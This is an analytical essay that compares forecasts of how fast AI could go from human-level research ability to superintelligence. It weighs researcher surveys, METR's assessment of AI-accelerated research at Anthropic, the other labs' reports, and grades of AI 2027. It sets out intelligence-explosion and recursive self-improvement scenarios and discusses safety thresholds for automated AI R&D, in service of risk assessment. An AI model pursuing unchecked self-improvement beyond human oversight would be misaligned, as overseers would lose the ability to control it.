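Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the year by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median answers about the gap did not change. Perhaps researchers learned something from the new systems about when human-level AI would arrive but nothing about what would follow, or perhaps people choose round numbers like 10% when they have little evidence.

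Other answers in the survey depended heavily on the wording, which makes it more likely that respondents were guessing. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for the half of the researchers who named years for given probabilities, and 34 years away for the half who gave probabilities for given years. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which is nearly the same event, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. That 69-year difference is more than twice as long as the period in the question about the gap.

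AI Impacts asked about the gap only with fixed periods of two and thirty years. For HLMI, this format produces later dates than the other format, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. If the other format also halved the estimate for the gap, the median would be about ten years.

Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but only 281 answered the two-year question about vastly better machines. If the same share holds for those 281, about 21 had thought hard about when HLMI would arrive, and they may not have thought about what comes after it. Respondents most often skipped the question about when AI would be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher, the event that starts a takeoff in most models.

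The sample also underrepresents people from industry, who were 61% as likely as the average researcher to respond. This could matter, because Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. They interviewed 25 researchers across the two groups in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Grace and colleagues checked whether non-response had distorted their own results and found no large effect.

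### Panels that stop at human level

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, gives dates only for human-level AI and doesn't cover the time from there to superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming they did, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

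Another question in the poll provides weak evidence about the gap. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would have an effect on the world comparable to the rise of humans. Their AGI forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If only AGI could have such an effect, the experts were giving roughly even odds that, if AGI arrived by about 2040, it would have that effect by then. But the calculation mixes an average with medians and uses AI's effect on the world as a stand-in for its ability.

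Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend greatly on who is asked. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, self-selected survey respondents gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than the institute's experts predicted for a less demanding level.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress in some forecasts that can already be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress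 and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

This is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner than the panels do, but it doesn't show who is right about the gap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can also agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about what happens once AI does the research.

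METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* addressed that later stage. It considered the prediction of some economic models that automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Such a forecast gives the speed of progress, so calculating the length of a gap from it also takes an estimate of how much progress the gap requires.

### Individual forecasts in late 2026

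*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts in November 2026 because of one document, METR's assessment of Anthropic. When several people revise their forecasts because of the same evidence, their agreement provides little additional evidence.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed down. He expects an SAR to lead "quickly" to TED-AI or ASI because it can build better AI, but he doesn't say how many months that would take.

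By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expected it to match the best experts in every field "soon thereafter", by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. A few months earlier, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. The newer forecast isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project, since Patel worked on the essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

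Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be gradual. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and described AI "much better than humans at almost everything". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that this is close to the future Christiano might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

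These forecasters use "superintelligence" for different levels of AI capability, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz sometimes applies the word to an SAR. Patel uses it to mean AI as good as the best experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. Christiano's description is closer to ASI.

Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* laid out a timeline that would fulfil this prediction, in which AI does all research engineering by December 2026, does all AI research by February 2027 and becomes powerful AI in March. Going from automated engineering to powerful AI takes about three and a half months. The post got this schedule by shortening the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of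 its length, so it isn't separate evidence for a short gap. The post gives powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance.

Most people who expect slower change have not said how long the gap would last either. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), Lambert (2026) argues that the culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. This is a reason to discount sudden agreement among people who work closely together, but it provides little evidence about how fast AI would improve once it did the research. Naam (2026) is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

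In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, so it makes little sense to ask how long AI will take to get from one point on the scale to another. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But slow adoption doesn't by itself imply a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, because those levels depend on what AI can do.

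In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the sceptic Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

| Forecaster | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 (213 answers) | HLMI | Machines vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
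| AI researchers, 2022 (371) and 2023 (281) | HLMI | Machines vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| AI researchers, all three surveys | HLMI | Technological progress about ten times as fast | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| Anthropic's forecast, as reconstructed by Redwood Research, 2025 | AI does all research engineering | AI at Nobel level in most disciplines | About 3.5 months |
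| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | AI equal to the best experts in every field | "Soon thereafter", by 2030 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI or ASI | "Quickly" |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
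| Erdil, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |

### Comparing like with like

Erdil and Kokotajlo offer the most direct comparison because both estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Their estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half or slightly more, which they agreed was not a huge difference. Their central forecasts are further apart, with Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil giving a median of 2040 for full automation.

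A forecast of an arrival date also implies a minimum probability of a short gap. Assume that no AI had reached the SAR level by November 2026. If superintelligence arrives within a year of then, AI must go from SAR to superintelligence in less than a year. Christiano's forecast therefore implies at least a one in three chance of a gap shorter than a year, if developers don't slow down. Erdil's 20% implies at least a 20% chance that AI goes from the SAR level to beating every human expert within about two years. The probabilities of gaps this short could be much higher, because AI could also reach the SAR level later and then advance just as quickly.

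The chance of a gap of two years or less is then about 10% for the median researcher in the surveys, at least 20% for Erdil, at least 33% for Christiano and about 50% for Lifland. Some of this range still comes from differing definitions. Erdil uses a lower end point than the others, Lifland measures the gap from the AC, and the surveyed researchers had to consider physical as well as cognitive professions.

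Forecasters disagree more about very long gaps. Lifland gives about a 20% chance that getting from AC to ASI takes more than ten years or so. The median researcher surveyed in 2023 left a 40% chance that machines would still not be vastly better than people thirty years after HLMI.

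## Is AI already speeding up AI research as the models require?

In takeoff models, AI speeds up research well before it can replace researchers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, software improves five times as fast with superhuman coders as it would without AI. They attributed about half of all progress to growing training compute, so overall capabilities would then rise about three times as fast as before ((5 + 1) ÷ 2). If they are right, a company that is close to building superhuman coders should already be progressing noticeably faster than it did in 2024 or 2025.

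### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

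Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous. The team said it would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's graph, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, so the older one must have been about 15. If one AECI point corresponds to about 15% more effective compute, as on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's effective compute used to grow about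 eightfold a year and now grows almost 60-fold a year.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

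Unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Mythos, a new class of Anthropic models larger than Opus, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the public models alone. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

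Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company gave as its reason that the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks among the removed material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take that finding on trust, although it matters more for the later steps than the doubling does.

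The AECI also leaves out much of what AI researchers do. It covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, while much of research is deciding which question to ask next. A company could double its rate of progress on the index without getting closer to an AI with the research taste of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The index is also becoming less precise for the best models, because they now solve nearly all of the tasks in some of Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has the same problem with its own tests.

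### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It had considerable doubt about this figure and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR argued partly by elimination. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative to AI but leaves new training methods and more or better researchers. In interviews, staff did not agree on the cause. Brinsa recounts that one researcher credited AI with letting people test many ideas they would once have dropped, since coding each one could take a day or more. Another thought that hiring had probably contributed most. A third, quoted by dprkay, favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. Cotra notes that METR's main reasons for crediting AI are redacted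 too.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old one. If software accounts for half of progress, it must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI (2 × 1.7 − 1). That is about half the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected with superhuman coders. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives a multiplier of about 1.6, if the same 80% of the speedup is due to AI.

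So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the models, in which the speedup multiplier for AI research is well above 1 before the automated coder (AC) arrives.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic estimated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. It had lowered its confidence in that judgement because models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026).

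METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It still thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

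The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company already has. Her conclusion depends partly on the comparison period, because METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, and the fastest sustained rate could be higher.

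Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work, and people still supervised the work. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

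The share of work is a poor measure of speed, however. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if researchers spend much of the saved time checking results or waiting for chips.

### What have Google DeepMind and OpenAI found?

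Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some components but humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

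In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements are compatible if AI is now doing work that the lab would otherwise need ever more people to do. New ideas get harder to find, so a growing contribution from AI may keep progress steady without speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure showing whether the pace had changed since October.

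OpenAI's results are in between. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also claimed to have built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company believes that AI is meaningfully speeding up its research but expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

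Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he calculated that by 1 September the best models should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of almost 27 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When he matched the estimates to the models the companies were using, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41.

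Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. Even a 12-minute horizon would not rule out a large speed-up, because a researcher can hand over dozens of short tasks a day. A horizon that short is a bigger problem for forecasts of the later levels, where AI has to run long projects without a person dividing them up.

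### Evidence from public data

In April 2026, before METR began its work at Anthropic, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in public results (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*). It used four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date. It then repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months.

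Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described their progress best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for earlier models. The switch to reasoning brought an immediate jump, and progress afterwards was two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, had not accelerated. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions unlike those that companies have recently trained models for. Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

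This is clear evidence that AI progress sped up, but not that AI caused it. People can also steepen the trend by introducing a new training method. This may even affect METR's result, because its comparison period starts in March 2024, before Anthropic had any reasoning models. A slow start to that period would make progress after October 2025 look faster.

Another approach is to count discoveries. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes*, examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. These records don't depend on companies' internal data and have no maximum score. But the number of discoveries can rise simply because more people are looking, and finding more software flaws does not make the next AI model better. Of the three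 fields, algorithms is the closest to AI research. METR also separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest shows who found each improvement, but its model is far smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Do researchers know how much AI helps them?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. The figure could still be consistent with overall AI progress going about twice as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, 12 times the labour makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast and speeds up overall progress about 2.2 times. By the same calculation, doubling labour would speed up overall progress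 by only about 20%.

People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to 2026, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Controlled trials can also underestimate AI's benefit, if programmers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI in case they have to do them by hand.

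In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR expects speed to overstate value, perhaps because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. When asked the same question about three dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a steady increase with no sign that they expected their gains to explode.

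Anthropic's staff survey drew stronger criticism. A May 2026 review by METR (2026) concluded that the survey, which appeared in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions at all. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts Anthropic's later report of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. It takes the claim to mean a fourfold labour uplift, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, and calls a gain that large very unlikely.

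Counts of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools became important. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because AI can produce more lines without producing more value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2 for the company's researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him, and his result would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job.

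### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra's post on METR's assessment is the best-known argument that the doubled pace leads directly to an intelligence explosion. Cotra first reasons that if software is improving two to three times as fast as before, and labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that speedup, or between four and nine times.

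She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while companies keep hiring people at roughly the same rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more help to sustain the new pace of progress, which is why she puts the uplift in late 2026 at about ten. Finally, she assumes that better AI will keep speeding up researchers, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

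A simplified calculation shows how a single doubling of the pace can lead to such a short forecast. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken about two years at the old pace. Suppose each further two years' worth of progress multiplies the pace by the same factor. The table shows how long the next eight years' worth would take.

| What happens to the pace after October 2026 | Months for each two years' worth of progress | Months for all eight years' worth |
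|---|---|---|
| It doubles each time | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11 |
| It rises by a quarter each time | 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 28 |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| It falls back to the old pace | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 96 |

The two rates of improvement in *AI Takeoff* imply that the step from the best human researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) takes two to twelve years of progress, so eight years is within the range. All four rows are consistent with progress having doubled by October 2026. The one-year forecast assumes that what happened once will keep happening, faster each time.

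One reason for doubt is that Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for acceleration without extra inputs at a gain of about 15% in research productivity per index point. If the labour uplift rose from none to tenfold while the AECI gained 29 points, the average gain was only about 8% per point. It would be lower if AI was already helping in October 2025, or if extra labour only partly makes up for a shortage of compute. But this average, like Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate, could hide a recent rise. Progress can also be fast below the threshold while a company keeps adding chips and staff, as Anthropic did that year.

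In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) also thinks the assessment supports early automation more strongly than it supports an explosion afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links. He thinks the first, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he used to believe. The last, from extra research effort to better AI, looks slightly stronger. He is less sure about the middle link, from more labour to more total research effort, because a shortage of compute could still hold research back later.

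He argues that a doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But it does not rule out a low ceiling on the speed of progress. Even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, ten times the labour would make software improve 2.4 times as fast, which matches the multiplier implied by Lifland and colleagues' estimate. At that elasticity, no amount of labour could make software improve more than 5.7 times as fast, so Anthropic could be progressing exactly as METR describes and already be over 40% of the way to the limit.

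### Would a one-off gain look any different?

Much of the evidence for acceleration is also consistent with a large one-time boost to AI research. More code per engineer, higher self-reported productivity and a growing share of work led by Claude all show that AI helps more than it used to, but not that the next improvement will help as much. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the gain could come mainly from automating coding, which a company can do only once.

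METR's graph is also consistent with a mixture of a sudden jump and a faster trend. dprkay fitted a jump when Mythos arrived and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to make use of the new model raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. Part of the 1.9 figure would then come from the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that above-trend compute may have caused the jump, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. METR's finding on training compute counts against this explanation, although it concerns the company's overall trend, not individual models.

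Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, could also have given a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to companies using a rising share of their compute for this training. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as the share becomes large, since a company that has raised its share from 5% to 50% can't raise it tenfold again.

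Spending on AI assistance has limits too. According to dprkay's reading of a graph published by OpenAI, a researcher at the company's 90th percentile for AI use was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if that usage costs OpenAI only a tenth as much, the company could afford only a few more doublings without cheaper models.

Compounding should make the graph curve upwards, whereas a one-off increase in speed should leave a straight line with a steeper slope. METR's estimate of 1.9 describes a straight line after October 2025, so it can't distinguish between them. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently, which would be a sign of compounding. But the margins of error on the scores are so wide that dprkay also thinks the true scores could lie on a single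 straight line, with no acceleration.

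## How well have these models predicted so far, and what could test the later steps?

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, starting in mid-2025, about benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and how much AI helps researchers, so people can already check the early part of its forecast. Nobody can yet check the steps beyond human level this way, but some measurements taken before AI reaches them can narrow the range of plausible forecasts for them.

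### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept to the schedule and 50% means that they moved half as fast. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. In July they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%.

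The individual results varied widely. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew faster than predicted. Todd notes that the story put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

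The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the forecasters originally shared, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the 65% to redate the takeoff. In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 moves the start to about 32 months after publication (December 2027) and the end to about 51 months (July 2029), so the takeoff lasts about a year and a half instead of a year. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

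This calculation assumes that if progress before takeoff is slow, every later step will be slow by the same proportion. The events of 2025 can't test that assumption, because AI was not yet doing the research. A company could fall behind the story's schedule because it bought fewer chips than expected, and still go through a fast takeoff once AI took over the research.

A pace of 75% isn't a bad result for the forecasters, either. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. At 75% of its pace, superintelligence would arrive 44 months after publication, in December 2028, the same year as Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion. An independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Five months of the story had therefore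 taken six months, a pace of about 83%.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the comparison, which probably raised the estimate, because SWE-bench scores had risen so slowly. They also recorded some clear misses. In the story, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had also hardly moved.

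Naam finds a much larger miss when he compares the story with work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI can do in the story are 111 times as long as in OpenAI's internal data (nearly seven doublings) and 114 times as long as in Google's. The forecast can be roughly accurate for METR's tasks but far too high for everyday research because METR's tasks come with clear instructions.

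Most other forecasters did worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. This is a reason to give less weight to similar surveys that expect a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, although forecasting a mathematical breakthrough is different from forecasting that gap.

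### Did the curves fit the data?

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model that had dated the superhuman coder (SC). The forecasters had given a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On such a curve, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time:

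total time = first doubling ÷ 0.1 = 4.5 months ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which puts AI about 36 doublings further back. The median date for the superhuman coder (SC) was still 2035.

titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers in the model mattered more, and that many other accelerating curves would fit the same data. One of their arguments for acceleration even pointed the wrong way. They had cited a shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. But if companies used to hold finished models back for longer, the early models were older than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower than a graph of release dates shows.

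Lifland agreed to remove that argument, and a later version of the model added uncertainty about the 10%. He and Kokotajlo defended the general approach, replying that many important factors have no good data and that leaving them out would make a forecast worse. They also thought the conceptual case for acceleration was strongest for very long tasks, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

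The 2025 forecasters are right that they couldn't wait for data on everything. But titotal's point about the curve also applies to takeoff models in which b, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, is below 1. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling of the progress multiplier takes six months, six doublings take about 18 months and sixty take 20. The date of ASI then depends almost entirely on b and the length of the first doubling, and hardly at all on how much better than humans an ASI has to be.

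### Five forecasts in twenty months

In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to earlier ones. The milestones in the table aren't identical, but any SAR, as the project now defines it, is also an AC.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median for the intelligence explosion: 2028 | Median for the SC: 2030 | First forecast |
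| December 2025 | Median for the AC: late 2029 | Median for the AC: early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Median for the AC: mid-2028 | Median for the AC: mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Median for the AC: November 2027 | Median for the AC: January 2030 | New methods |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | New evidence |

The December revision came mostly from a change of method, including the corrected treatment of how AI speeds up research. The April revision was based more on evidence. After METR revised its test and evaluated newer models, such as Gemini 3 and Opus 4.6, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had lowered his to 4.5.

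Part of the April change in Kokotajlo's date came from lowering the time horizon he required for an AC from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings of four months each, or about six months, which is a third of the total change.

In August the forecasters added coding uplift and revenue as ways of dating the AC, and their dates moved only slightly. They remained very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Lifland also wrote that his 2025 forecast for the SC, a median of 2030, now looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors expected an SAR in 2027.

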